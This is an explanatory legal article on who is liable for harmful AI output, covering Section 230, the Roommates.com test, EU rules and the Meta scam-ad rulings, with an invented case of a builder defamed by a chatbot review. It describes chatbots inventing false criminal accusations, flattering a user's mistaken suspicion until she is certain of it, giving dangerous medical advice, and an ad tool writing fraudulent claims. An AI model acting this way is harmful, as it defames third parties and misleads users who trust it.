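# Who is responsible for harmful AI output: the user who prompts or the company whose model responds

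## The parties, the legal questions and the basic terms

The law of liability for AI output determines who is legally responsible when an AI model returns text or images that harm someone. At least two parties contribute to every output. The user gives the model a prompt, which can be text, an image or a document. The provider is the company that runs the model, which turns the prompt into an output. Courts have faced a similar problem since the 1990s with websites, which display what their users write and often edit, arrange or promote it. Rulings on AI models are recent and few, so lawyers on both sides argue from the website cases.

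In an invented example, Anna Lund has paid a deposit to a builder, Peter Holt, and wrongly believes that he has run off with it. Holt has sent the money back, but her bank has delayed it. She tells a chatbot that Holt took her deposit and never came back, and asks for a review strong enough to make people take notice, for a website where customers rate tradesmen.

The model may do little more than tidy Anna's punctuation and repeat her accusation. This is repetition, where the false statement is in the output because it was in the prompt. Or the model may add a motive and a pattern of behaviour, writing that Holt meant to keep the money from the start and that he picks customers who live alone. This is elaboration, the addition of new content to what the user supplied.

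Suppose instead that the review includes a false claim that Holt was convicted of fraud in 2019. This is invention, meaning harmful content that the prompt neither contained nor requested. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a briefing for the US Congress, describes a real complaint of this kind. A man alleged that an AI summary on Microsoft's search engine Bing had mixed facts about him with facts about someone with a similar name who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy. The difference between elaboration and invention is a matter of degree. A user who asks for a forceful review invites some embellishment, and a court may have to decide how much.

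Preservation and amplification depend on what happens to the material beyond a single reply. In preservation, the system keeps what a user supplied and uses it again later, for the same user or for others. For example, the chatbot might store Anna's note and draw on it months later to warn another customer against Holt. Amplification means spreading or strengthening what the user supplied. The provider might place Anna's review in a public feed where thousands of people see it. The chatbot can also strengthen Anna's suspicion without any audience, by agreeing with her every evening for a week that Holt is a criminal until she is certain of it.

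One conversation can involve all five, and then Holt's lawyer has to work out which sentence came from where.

### Who is involved

Besides the user and the provider, there is often a platform that carries the output to other people, in this case the review website. The provider and the platform may be the same company, as when a social network runs its own chatbot. The provider may also have licensed its model from the firm that trained it, and that firm could be a defendant too.

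Holt is the most familiar kind of victim, a third person who took no part in the conversation. The user can also be the victim. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a suit by a Florida pastor who alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice and that he delayed treatment until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. In a case like that, the user's own conduct still matters, but as a possible reason to reduce the damages he can recover.

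The model itself is not a party. In the summer of 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held in a computer-hacking case that a person, and not the AI agent, does the "accessing" that federal hacking law forbids, according to a report on Techdirt's *negligence* page. The hard part is working out which person. Brown (2026), in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, raises the possibility that a chatbot could count as a separate speaker. A victim would gain little from that, since a chatbot has no money and cannot appear in court. The law professor Eugene Volokh, whom Brown cites, warns that a person libelled by a chatbot would also have no recourse against anyone if the law shielded companies from claims over libellous output.

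### How prompt and model produce an output

A language model generates text by predicting one word at a time (strictly, one fragment of a word). Its developer trains it on a very large body of text, which sets how strongly the model associates words with one another. Given a prompt, the model calculates how likely each possible next word is, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The selection is normally partly random, so the same prompt can produce different outputs, as the Congressional Research Service notes. A small change in the prompt's wording can also change the output.

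Providers usually put their own instructions ahead of the user's prompt, where the user does not see them. These instructions may set a friendly tone or forbid accusations against named people. Providers use safeguards, meaning training, filters and instructions intended to stop certain outputs. Training can teach the model to refuse a request, while filters check the prompt before it reaches the model or the output before it reaches the user.

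The claim in the review that Holt was convicted of fraud therefore has no author in the ordinary sense. Anna named him and asked for something forceful. Training had made the model likely to produce "fraud" near "deposit" and "never returned". A hidden instruction to write vividly could have made the word more likely still, a filter could have caught the sentence, and the random draw determined whether it appeared that day. If any of these had been different, the sentence might not have appeared, so asking who caused it does not help a court much.

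The user controls the prompt, and the company controls nearly everything else that shapes the response. But this control does not let the company foresee every response. Brown points out that Alphabet cannot predict everything its Gemini assistant will say, even though it trained the assistant and set limits on it.

### Is the content someone else's?

Public argument about AI liability often treats three legal questions as one. Does the law protect the provider from liability because the content is someone else's? If not, has the provider committed a wrong? If several parties have, how much does each pay?

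In the United States, Section 230 shields online services from some liability for content that others provide. Congress passed it in 1996 because, according to the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), earlier courts had held that a service that removed some offensive posts was liable for those it failed to remove, which made it safer to moderate nothing. Under the statute, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, a court may not treat an online service "as the publisher or speaker" of "information provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online.

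The words "in part" mean that two parties can be responsible for the same AI-generated sentence, and a company that helped to develop it cannot treat it as entirely someone else's. Many American courts apply the material contribution test, considering whether the service contributed to what makes the content unlawful. Section 230 immunity extends beyond defamation, and courts have also used it to dismiss negligence and housing discrimination claims, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024). Its exceptions include federal criminal law and intellectual property law, so a provider cannot raise it against a copyright claim.

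Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, thinks an AI output doesn't count as information from someone else, because the chatbot creates the content. Justice Neil Gorsuch leaned the same way during a Supreme Court argument in 2023, as GZERO Media reports. He remarked that AI generates poetry and polemics, which goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content". His wording closely follows the statute, whose definition of a protected service includes software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content".

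The Congressional Research Service sets out the opposing argument, which starts from the facts that ChatGPT produces nothing until someone prompts it and that other people wrote its training text. Two federal trial courts had already protected search engines that suggested damaging search terms, reasoning that the suggestions only showed what other users and websites had connected with a name. The argument is that a chatbot completes a sentence in much the same way. This analogy suits some outputs better than others. Scholars cited by the Service place AI products on a spectrum from a search engine that retrieves existing pages to a "creative engine."

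On the wording alone, a provider has a fair claim to the shield when the model merely repeats Anna's accusation. Its claim is weak for the fraud conviction, because no other person provided that information. The motive and the pattern of behaviour fall between these two cases, and most of the argument will be about additions like these.

The point was still largely open in August 2026, when *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), advice to clients from the law firm Crowell & Moring, described it as unsettled in the courts. Companies have sometimes not raised the defence. An expert who spoke to Fortune (2025) noted that Character.AI, a chatbot company facing lawsuits over harm to users, had not invoked Section 230, and took this as a sign that the industry doubts it would work. This is weak evidence, since defendants also drop arguments for tactical reasons.

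A company that qualifies for Section 230 protection may still face a long case. In the Meta decision, which arose from thousands of suits over allegedly addictive social media, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and does not protect a company from being sued. If a trial judge rejects the defence, the company must normally wait for the final judgment before it can appeal. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech to …*, objects that small services must now pay to fight claims that Section 230 would eventually defeat.

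Busch (2023) contrasts the American liability shield, which he calls absolute apart from a few exceptions, with the European Union's, which protects a host only while it does not know that it is hosting illegal content. The current European rule is Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter II* reproduces with its official recitals. Under Article 6, a service that stores information at a user's request is not liable for it if the service does not know that it is illegal, or acts quickly to remove it or block access once it does know. For damages claims, a host also loses protection if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent.

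A host loses this exemption if it takes an active role, meaning one that gives it knowledge of the content or control over it. The recitals also exclude information that comes from the service itself. Anna's stored note fits the wording of Article 6, but the fraud conviction does not, because no user supplied it.

### Has the provider committed a wrong?

A defendant that loses its legal protection from liability is not automatically liable. The victim can then try to prove a case, but may still fail. The Congressional Research Service makes this point about Section 230. According to the recitals in Hannes Snellman, the European rules likewise determine only when a service cannot be liable, while other EU or national law determines when it is.

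For Holt, the other law would be defamation. At common law, the judge-made law of England and the countries that inherited it, a publisher is broadly anyone who takes part in communicating a defamatory statement to a person other than its subject. A newspaper that prints a libellous letter can therefore be liable along with the letter's writer. Meta accepted before the Ninth Circuit that without Section 230 an online service would be in the same position as print, television and radio publishers. A chatbot's provider may be a publisher even if Anna never posts the review, because showing it to Anna already communicates it to someone other than Holt. Holt would still have to meet the other requirements of defamation, which in the United States generally include showing that the statement was false and that the provider was at fault in making it. Fault is hard to establish when no employee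 wrote or read the sentence.

A company can win at this stage, as Twitter did in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), when the Supreme Court found it not liable over an algorithm that recommended Islamic State material to users. The Court decided the case under the law on aiding terrorism and did not interpret Section 230, although Crowell & Moring treat the case as part of that statute's history. If Section 230 were repealed, the First Amendment, which protects free speech, might still block some claims over decisions to carry other people's words, though it probably protects less than Section 230 does (Brannon and Holmes, *Section 230*, 2024).

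The debate over safeguards is largely about fault, although writers often treat it as a debate about Section 230's shield. The law professor Jess Miers told Brown that providers are at least partial creators of what their chatbots produce, which puts them outside Section 230. Miers also finds it hard to justify liability where a company has taken reasonable precautions and a user has deliberately got round them. These views are compatible because they address different questions. A provider that counts as a creator has no shield, but it can still defend a negligence claim by showing that it behaved reasonably. That defence does not work against a claim that does not depend on fault.

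### Who pays how much?

Suppose Anna posts the elaborated review, the website leaves it up after Holt complains, and a court finds Anna, the provider and the website all liable. Holt can recover the loss of customers only once. Under comparative fault, the court divides the damages among the parties according to their share of the blame. Under joint and several liability, Holt may collect the whole sum from any one of them, most likely the provider, which may then seek contribution from the others.

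Brown quotes the law professor Eric Goldman's suggestion that the law might come to treat the model and the prompting user as "some kind of co-creators", a status without clear precedent. Even if courts accepted that description, they would still need a rule for dividing liability, because co-creators may not be equally to blame. Section 230 also affects who bears the loss. If it shields the website, Holt recovers nothing from the site, however long it left the review up, and the loss falls on Anna, the provider or Holt himself.

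## Roommates.com: the American test for when a website helps create content

The material contribution test comes from a case against Roommates.com, a website that matched people who had a room to let with people looking for one. The site required each new subscriber to fill in a profile before searching or posting. Two Californian fair housing groups sued the company. They alleged that it broke federal and state law by sorting people online by sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, which a housing broker may not do in an office. The trial judge dismissed the federal claims under Section 230. In April 2008 the Ninth Circuit reversed the dismissal by eight votes to three, as Goldman (2008) reported in *Roommates.com Denied 230 Immunity by Ninth Circuit En Banc (With My Comments)*. The judges ruled separately on each feature of the site.

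### Questions, filters and a blank box

Roommates.com required subscribers to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children. Writing for the majority in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC*, Kozinski (2008) said the company had no protection for asking these questions, because it had written them itself and nobody else had provided them. The three dissenters agreed on this point.

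The answers were a harder case, because they came from subscribers. Subscribers chose them from drop-down menus, and the site displayed them on profile pages. Someone looking for a room, for example, had to say whether they would live with straight or gay men, only straight men, only gay men or no men. The company argued that each subscriber supplied the information and took the last step before publication. Kozinski accepted that subscribers created their profiles but held that the company had helped to develop them, because it required subscribers to answer in order to use the service and wrote the list of permitted answers. He compared the subscriber to a cinema projectionist, who presses the final button but is not the film's only producer. By the same reasoning, an AI provider would struggle to escape responsibility merely because the user pressed "enter".

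In her dissent, Judge Margaret McKeown said that users could leave their roommate preferences blank, in which case the site included every option. She thought a menu only sorts what the user has already decided to say.

The company also lost protection for its filtering. The site used the compulsory answers to decide which listings a subscriber could find and which email alerts they received. A man who identified himself as gay received no alert about a room if its owner excluded gay men, and parents received none about homes marked "no children". Kozinski distinguished this from an ordinary search engine, which does not use unlawful criteria to limit its results.

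The form ended with a blank box headed "Additional Comments", where the site invited subscribers to describe themselves and the roommate they wanted. Some wrote openly discriminatory comments, including one who was "NOT looking for black muslims". The company kept its protection for all of these comments because it had published them as written, had not suggested that anyone discriminate, and could not have separated the unlawful comments from the lawful ones without reading them all. The housing groups argued that the earlier questions had primed people to discriminate in the box as well, but the majority thought any such influence was too weak to count.

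Roommates.com eventually won the case anyway. The trial judge ruled that the questions, profiles and matching broke housing law, ordered the company to stop and awarded the housing groups $494,714.40 in legal fees. On appeal, Kozinski (2012) set all of this aside in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommate.com*. Federal law forbids discrimination in the sale or rental of a "dwelling", which he read as an independent home, so the law stops "at the front door" and does not govern whom people choose to live with. A wider reading would have raised constitutional concerns about privacy and intimate relationships. He interpreted California's law the same way.

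### What counts as a material contribution

Section 230 does not define "development", and the 2008 judges disagreed about how much it covers. On a broad reading, a website would develop content merely by offering a box to type in, and the protection would disappear. On a narrow reading, the word would mean no more than "creation", which the statute already mentions separately. Kozinski chose a meaning in between, under which a website helps to develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality", but not if it adds to the content in some other way.

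In his examples, an editor who corrects the spelling of a user's message, or cuts it for length, keeps protection even if the message is libellous. But an editor who deletes "not" from a sentence saying that someone did not steal a piece of art loses protection, because the deletion created the libel. He also said that a search engine remains protected when someone uses it to look for a "white roommate", because it is a neutral tool that serves both lawful and unlawful searches.

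The majority also had to explain an awkward precedent from its own court. In 1999 someone using a computer in Berlin created a false dating profile of the actress Christianne Carafano, with her photographs, her home address and answers suggesting that she wanted a one-night stand. She received a threatening, sexually explicit fax and stayed away from home with her son for months. The dating site had asked more than fifty multiple-choice questions and offered suggestive answers to some of them. Thomas (2003), in *Carafano v. Metrosplash.com, Inc*, nevertheless held that Section 230 protected the site, partly because "no profile has any content until a user actively creates it".

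Five years later the Ninth Circuit kept the result but withdrew that reason as too broad. Kozinski explained that the site deserved protection because the impostor had made up the libel without any encouragement and against the site's policies. The menus did nothing to "enhance the defamatory sting" of the profile. This weakens the argument that a chatbot writes nothing until someone prompts it, because in the Ninth Circuit that fact alone no longer settles who developed the content.

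### How other courts have applied the test

The Tenth Circuit put more weight on encouragement. Accusearch sold private telephone records through its website, Abika.com. Customers ordered the records, outside researchers obtained them, and Accusearch passed them on. It argued that the information came from the researchers and the telephone companies.

Hartz (2009), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Accusearch Inc*, rejected the defence. He held that Accusearch had developed the records, because to develop something can mean to make it visible or usable, and the website had exposed confidential information to its customers. That definition would cover almost any publisher, so he read "responsible" narrowly, reasoning that the builder of a highway is not responsible for a bank robber who escapes along it. A service is responsible for offensive content only if it "specifically encourages development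 of what is offensive about the content". Accusearch met this test because it had paid people to find records that it knew the law protected, and it had to give up $199,692.71 in profits.

Hartz contrasted this with an earlier case in which America Online had bought stock prices from a supplier and displayed some that were wrong. America Online kept its protection because it had not asked for the errors. An AI provider can similarly argue that it did not ask for false output, although in its case no outside supplier made the error.

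The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and nearby states, limited when a website could be held liable for encouraging content. Gibbons, in *Jones v. Dirty World Entm't Recordings, et al*, describes TheDirty.com as a gossip site where users sent in anonymous posts and the operator, Nik Richie, chose which to publish and added his own comments. Sarah Jones, a former cheerleader for the Cincinnati Bengals, sued over several posts about her. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog reports in *Siding with Sister Circuits, Sixth Circuit Enforces Immunity Under Communications Decency* that a jury awarded her more than $300,000 and the appeal court overturned the award in 2014.

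The trial court had held that the site encouraged defamation through its provocative name and that Richie ratified the posts by commenting on them. Walz (2014) welcomed the reversal in *Sixth Circuit's Decision in Jones v. Dirty World Entertainment Recordings LLC Repairs*, noting that Richie's comments were not themselves defamatory. A comment added after a post is published cannot contribute to what made the post unlawful, so a site does not become liable for a post by adopting it.

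The rule does not protect the remark itself. In October 2025 a federal judge in Missouri considered the case of a state senator who had reposted a false claim that a man was the gunman at a Super Bowl parade and added a call to close the border. The judge refused to apply Section 230 to the senator's own post. In his blog post *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, Eric Goldman agreed that the added words fell outside the law, though he thought they were harmless and the legal claim should have failed. Suppose Anna complains to a chatbot about her builder, Holt, and it replies that he is obviously a crook. *Jones* would help the provider defend against a suit over Anna's accusation, but not one over the chatbot's reply.

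Two cases brought by locksmiths concern websites that processed what users gave them. In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (Ninth Circuit, 2016), the owner of a locksmith business argued that Yelp had made a hostile review its own by turning it into a star rating. The court disagreed, because the stars only combined scores that users had chosen. In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), the federal appeal court in Washington, D.C. went further and protected search engines that had turned dishonest locksmiths' false addresses, or rough descriptions of where they worked, into pins on a map. Although a pin can be more precise than the information behind it, the court reasoned that the dishonest firms had supplied that information and that the software treated honest and dishonest firms alike.

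*Marshall's Locksmith* is probably the most useful of these precedents for an AI provider, because the court allowed a machine to turn vague information into something more exact. But a map pin only shows where a business is, without adding a reason to distrust its owner.

### Where the test is weak

Judges must identify what makes content unlawful before they can decide whether a website contributed to it, and their answer can settle the case. America Online had asked for the stock prices, so it would have faced a greater risk of liability if the judges had treated the prices themselves, rather than the errors in them, as the offending content. McKeown made a similar point about libel in her dissent from Kozinski's opinion. A statement is not defamatory until someone communicates it to a third person, so on a literal reading every website that displays a libel contributes to its unlawfulness.

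Holt's case depends on the same choice. If the unlawful part of the review is the false claim that he ran off with a deposit, Anna supplied it and the model only embellished it. If a court looks at each accusation separately, the model supplied some of the worst ones. Kozinski's remark about the "defamatory sting" favours the second approach. The model added little by writing that Holt "vanished", since Anna had said that he never came back. But its claim that he picks customers who live alone makes him sound like a predator, which comes close to deleting the word "not".

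McKeown also thought the test was circular, because a court is supposed to use Section 230 to decide whether it may consider unlawfulness in the first place. Kozinski answered that a judge needs to look only at the claimant's allegations and can decide later whether they are true. This is logically sound but can be hard on defendants. Roommates.com lost its protection for contributing to alleged illegality, although the court found in 2012 that it had not broken the law.

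The line between a neutral tool and encouragement is also unclear. According to Eric Goldman's blog post *Roommates.com Infects the Tenth Circuit*, the 2008 opinion uses the phrase "neutral tools" five times and never defines it. DMLP's *Feeding the Hand that Bites* criticises Hartz for adding a moral element to a definition that Congress had written in neutral terms. In practice, a site is protected when it gives users a blank text box, but not when it requires them to answer an unlawful question. The legal blog Volokh Conspiracy described a case between these two, a site that expressly asks people for defamatory information about others, and expected it to lose protection. A company that sold a chatbot specifically for writing ruinous reviews would be close to that example. A general-purpose chatbot would not be, although a hidden instruction to write as harshly as possible might change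 that.

Some recent decisions have found encouragement more readily. In August 2025 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, let the government proceed with its case against EZ Lynk, an app store for car software, some of which disabled pollution controls. The court relied on allegations that the company had recruited the developers of this software and worked with them to make it compatible. Goldman objects in his roundup that every app store works with developers in this way. He is more critical of judges who deny protection to any service that "shapes" content, because they leave out the requirement that the service contribute to what makes the content unlawful. Under that looser standard, almost anything a chatbot rewrites would fall outside Section 230.

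### Is a model a neutral tool?

Roommates.com gave its users a form that limited what they could say, but the site didn't write anything for them. A chatbot lets users type anything, as the site's comment box did, and then writes its own answer. Both sides can therefore find support in the 2008 opinion.

A provider would first argue that its blank prompt box does not require or suggest unlawful prompts, and that the same process turns every prompt into text, whether the user wants a birthday poem or a libel. The user supplies the output's subject and purpose. The company cannot tell a true accusation against a builder from a false one without investigating, which was also the difficulty with the comments on Roommates.com. Its terms of use may forbid defamation, as the dating site's policies did. McKeown argued that Congress expected protected services to process what users supply, because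 the statute describes protected software as able to "digest" and "reorganize" content.

This argument is strongest on the word "responsible", which the statute applies to creation as well as development. A provider could admit that its model created a sentence but deny that the company was responsible for it in Hartz's sense, arguing that it trained the model to be accurate and did nothing to encourage the falsehood. By this reasoning, the company is like the builder of a highway, who isn't responsible for how Anna drives on it.

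The reply is that each neutral tool in these cases worked on information that someone else had supplied. Subscribers wrote the comments, dishonest locksmiths gave the addresses, and a supplier sent America Online the wrong prices. A company that relies on Section 230 must therefore identify the other provider. It cannot name Anna as the source of the invented fraud conviction for Peter Holt. If the company is not responsible for that statement either, nobody is, and there is no other provider of the kind the statute requires. The company might name the people who wrote the training text, but none of them wrote that Holt was a convicted fraudster, whereas America Online's supplier sent the exact figures that appeared on the screen.

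The reply seems stronger for inventions than for elaboration, where Anna did ask for a forceful review and the dispute is over how much she asked for. A court could treat her request as the source of everything a reasonable writer might have added, or only of the accusation she made. Kozinski told judges to resolve close cases in the website's favour, which helps the provider. But his reason was that hosts should not have to answer for failing to remove other people's posts, and that reason is weaker when the company's own model wrote the words.

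*Walters v. OpenAI*, the best-known American defamation suit over a chatbot's inventions, did not settle whether Section 230 covers chatbots. Who wrote the content can already decide cases about advertising, the subject of *Bouck v. Meta*. *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over fraudulent investment advertisements on Meta's platforms because the plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta co-created them.

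### Appealing a refusal of protection

*California v. Meta*, a social media case decided in August 2026, requires companies to wait for a final judgment before they can appeal as of right. The decision depended on what Section 230 protects companies from. Meta and TikTok had argued that it protects them from the trial itself, so an appeal afterwards would come too late.

Federal courts normally allow one appeal, at the end of a case. EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief in the case, explains that parties could otherwise make lawsuits longer and more expensive by appealing each decision. A narrow exception covers rulings that conclusively settle an important question separate from the merits and that a court could not effectively review after judgment. The Ninth Circuit found that Meta met none of these conditions.

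Meta based its main argument on a sentence in Section 230 about conflicting state laws, under which "no cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed". Meta said that the first half must bar lawsuits altogether, or the second half would be enough by itself. The judges read the sentence as a rule that federal law overrides state law. They suggested that Congress might have used both phrases to cover court orders as well as damages, or simply to be safe. The Senate had added the sentence among what a congressional report called "minor modifications", and the judges thought it would be surprising if these had included a new right not to stand trial. Congress had granted "immunity from suit" in plain words elsewhere, for example in an antitrust statute.

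Earlier Ninth Circuit opinions had sometimes called Section 230 an immunity from suit. The judges dismissed this as loose wording, since none of those opinions had decided whether it was one. The Tenth Circuit had decided that question in 2016 and had also concluded that it was not. The trial judge in Meta's case had also said she might return to the Section 230 question later, so her ruling was not conclusive.

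Critics think the judges missed the purpose of the law. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), argues that the law's main benefit is to end weak cases early, so that websites don't delete lawful posts to avoid the cost of a lawsuit. He counts more than 3,000 lawsuits that can now go ahead. Cope also worries that websites will remove users' speech. EFF, the digital rights group that published her article, says the decision contradicts the statute's text and goals and the court's own rulings.

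The critics' best evidence is the Roommates.com opinion, in which Kozinski wrote that Section 230 must protect websites "from having to fight costly and protracted legal battles" and warned of "death by ten thousand duck-bites". The 2026 opinion cites his decision several times without discussing this passage. But Kozinski was telling judges how to decide close cases and did not consider when a company may appeal. Trial judges can still dismiss a case at the start or permit an early appeal, although the judge in the social media litigation had refused Meta's request for one.

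The loss is therefore smaller than Masnick suggests, but it could matter a lot to AI providers. In a case like Holt's, a judge may want to see the prompt, the company's hidden instructions and earlier versions of the review before deciding who supplied which accusation. The company would have to hand these over, and it normally could not appeal immediately if the judge then ruled against it.

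## Meta's advertising tools: rewriting a user's message versus spreading it

On 24 March 2026 Richard Seeborg, chief judge of the federal trial court for northern California, ruled on two lawsuits over fraudulent advertisements for shares on Facebook and Instagram. In *Bouck v. Meta* he refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, because the investors alleged that Meta's AI had written some of the false statements. In *Suddeth v. Meta* he accepted the Section 230 defence, because the plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread what the scammers made. Both rulings came before anyone had presented evidence, when a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so neither establishes what Meta's tools did.

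*Bouck v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the investors' account of the scammers' "pump-and-dump" schemes, in which holders of cheap shares persuade others to buy, then sell their own once the price has risen. One advertisement appeared to show Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America, promoting an investment group with claimed returns of 30 to 40 percent a day. Nothing suggests she was involved. People who responded entered private groups on WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, where fake advisers told them to buy shares in China Liberal Education Holdings. The price rose from $5.32 to $7.90 in eight days in January 2025. The scammers' accomplices had secretly acquired 240 million shares and were selling them to the victims. When the market learned of this, the price fell to 15 cents. The investors put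 their losses at more than $300 million.

### What the scammers supplied and what the tool added

The investors based their case on three of Meta's advertising tools. Seeborg described them in a passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026). Flexible Format selects an advertisement's images, layout and placement. Dynamic Creative recombines an advertiser's pictures, text and buttons into versions for different viewers. Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to produce new text and images, for example by rewording an advertisement for another audience. The investors alleged that the scammers used these tools to run at least 86 versions of the Subramanian advertisement.

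On this account, the scammers supplied the scheme, the celebrity and the promise of huge returns. Seeborg relied on a Reuters journalist's experiment to show what Meta might have added. The journalist prompted Advantage+ Creative for an advertisement asking whether people were "interested in making 10% weekly returns". The tool produced several that used those words, but it also wrote new lines, including one that began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and offered "steady weekly income with our proven system".

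The journalist had not mentioned a proven system. Seeborg called the new wording "patently fraudulent". He accepted that the tool would not have written it "without the inspiration from the scammers", but he still attributed all of it to Meta: "that language is still the creation of Meta". So a user's prompt can be necessary for a sentence without making the user its only author.

This reasoning would help Peter Holt. Anna's request for a forceful review prompted the claim that he picks customers who live alone, but under Seeborg's approach the words count as the provider's. Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* similarly suggests that Section 230 may cover a model's output only where it copies existing material word for word.

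Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had provided everything unlawful. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) reports that Judge Seeborg answered that Section 230 lets a service "structure the information provided by users" but not create the information itself. This is consistent with how the Ninth Circuit now explains its decision on Christianne Carafano's false dating profile, where the site's menus had not made the libel worse. By contrast, the phrase "proven system" makes a fraudulent offer worse because it gives the reader another false reason to trust it.

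The factual basis was weaker than the legal reasoning. The Reuters experiment showed what Advantage+ Creative could write, but didn't establish whether it had written any of these scammers' ads. The scammers might have produced all 86 versions with Dynamic Creative, by shuffling their own pictures and slogans. The case ended before the investors had to prove that Meta's AI wrote a false sentence that any of them read.

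### Creator or contributor?

Seeborg followed a 2024 decision by another judge of the same court, P. Casey Pitts, in *Forrest v. Meta*. Scammers had used the likeness of Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining magnate, in fraudulent cryptocurrency advertisements. Forrest alleged that Meta "ultimately determines what the completed, paid-for ads will look like" and that its tools automatically favoured versions that viewers were more likely to interact with. Pitts held that Meta's part in creating the advertisements was a factual dispute, which he could not resolve under Section 230 at that stage. American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout* reports that the case has since reached discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. That evidence may reveal more than *Bouck* did about how the tools work.

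Seeborg read *Forrest* to mean that a company can lose protection by adjusting an advertisement's appearance to attract more interest. That seems too broad, because a better layout may bring a fraud more victims without making the offer any more false. The allegation that Meta generated text is a stronger reason to deny protection, and Seeborg said it made the investors' case stronger than Forrest's.

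Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers who wrote about the March decision, still think Seeborg went too far. They argue that a generative tool should count as neutral. They also object to the word "creation", because Seeborg could have held that Meta had materially contributed to the advertisements, which is all that the Ninth Circuit's test requires. In their view, contributors, like accomplices, are normally liable only if they knew about the wrong, whereas creators may be liable directly. They give the example of false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal law on trademarks and unfair competition, where a plaintiff need not prove intent. A company might then be liable simply because its tool generated the advertisement.

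The choice of word makes no difference under Section 230, because the statute withholds protection from anyone responsible for "creation or development". Whether knowledge matters depends on the law under which the victim sues. The investors accused Meta of aiding and abetting fraud, so they still had to show that it knew of the fraud. But Baran and her co-authors were right that the choice of word could have consequences outside Section 230, as the investors found out in June.

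Seeborg let the fraud claim proceed because he thought the advertisements were so absurd that a jury could infer that Meta knew of the fraud, given that they had passed its review. Meta replied that its review was largely automated. He called this answer "confounding" because Meta had chosen to automate it. He also thought Meta might have learned of the fraud earlier, when a scammer asked its tool for an advertisement with a celebrity, a secret chat room and fantastic returns.

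This part of the ruling could affect chatbots more than the part on Section 230. If a company knows whatever its software has processed, then every provider knows what is in every prompt, and a legal requirement of knowledge gives it little protection. Tushnet objects that Meta did not have specific knowledge of these advertisements and that the ruling penalises it for reviewing them automatically instead of not at all. She also notes that the investors would have to explain why they reasonably relied on offers that the judge found ridiculous. Eric Goldman's blog criticises Seeborg for passing quickly over the question of when a machine can "know" something. His ruling is narrower than these criticisms suggest, because it concerns fraud that anyone could see at a glance, whereas a false accusation against a builder is not obvious in that way.

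The claims for negligence and unjust enrichment also survived. The investors lost their contract claim because Meta's terms forbid users to post scams but do not promise that Meta will stop them.

### Spreading what the scammers made

In a similar fraud, scammers used the name and photograph of John Suddeth, a Florida investment professional, along with quotations they had invented for him, to promote Pheton Holdings, a Chinese healthcare company whose shares lost about 90 percent of their value within minutes in July 2025. Suddeth sued on behalf of himself and other financial professionals whose identities scammers had taken.

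Suddeth's complaint described the scammers as the only authors of the advertisements. According to *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), from the same district court, they bought advertising space through Meta's Ads Manager, uploaded finished material and chose a setting that sent anyone who clicked to WhatsApp. Meta then reviewed the advertisements and used machine learning to find the people most likely to respond. Suddeth's lawyers argued that Meta had developed the content by increasing its "visibility and impact".

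Seeborg called this "nothing more than an averment of facilitation". The advertisements were unlawful because they used real advisers' likenesses and invented their endorsements, and only the scammers had decided to do that. He accepted that Meta's tools might have helped the fraud succeed, but that was not enough, because the tools were neutral and the scammers had chosen to misuse them.

He relied on two Ninth Circuit decisions. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a mother sued the operator of a website that hosted anonymous discussion groups over a drug sale that led to her son's death. The site had recommended groups and notified users of new posts, and the court held that such features help other people communicate but "are not content in and of themselves". In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), the court applied the same reasoning to a dating app on which an underage boy had met men who assaulted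 him.

Meta used machine learning in both *Bouck* and *Suddeth*, so the use of AI does not explain the difference between them. The deciding question for Seeborg was whether the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's software had written anything. Crowell & Moring also cite *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which the northern California court held that a service keeps its protection when it uses generative AI to moderate posts.

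It is hard for a victim to know whether a scammer or Meta's model wrote a particular sentence, because the finished advertisement does not show it. Suddeth said in his complaint that only Meta had the full facts. Two groups of victims could therefore get different results because one had found out more about the tools or had better lawyers. Seeborg gave Suddeth 21 days to amend his complaint. Suddeth and another adviser did so but dropped their claims about the advertisements, and they now say that the impersonation took place only in WhatsApp groups, according to The Next Web's *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit* (2026). Meta called this concession "fatal". At a hearing in August 2026, Seeborg described Meta's arguments for dismissal as "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

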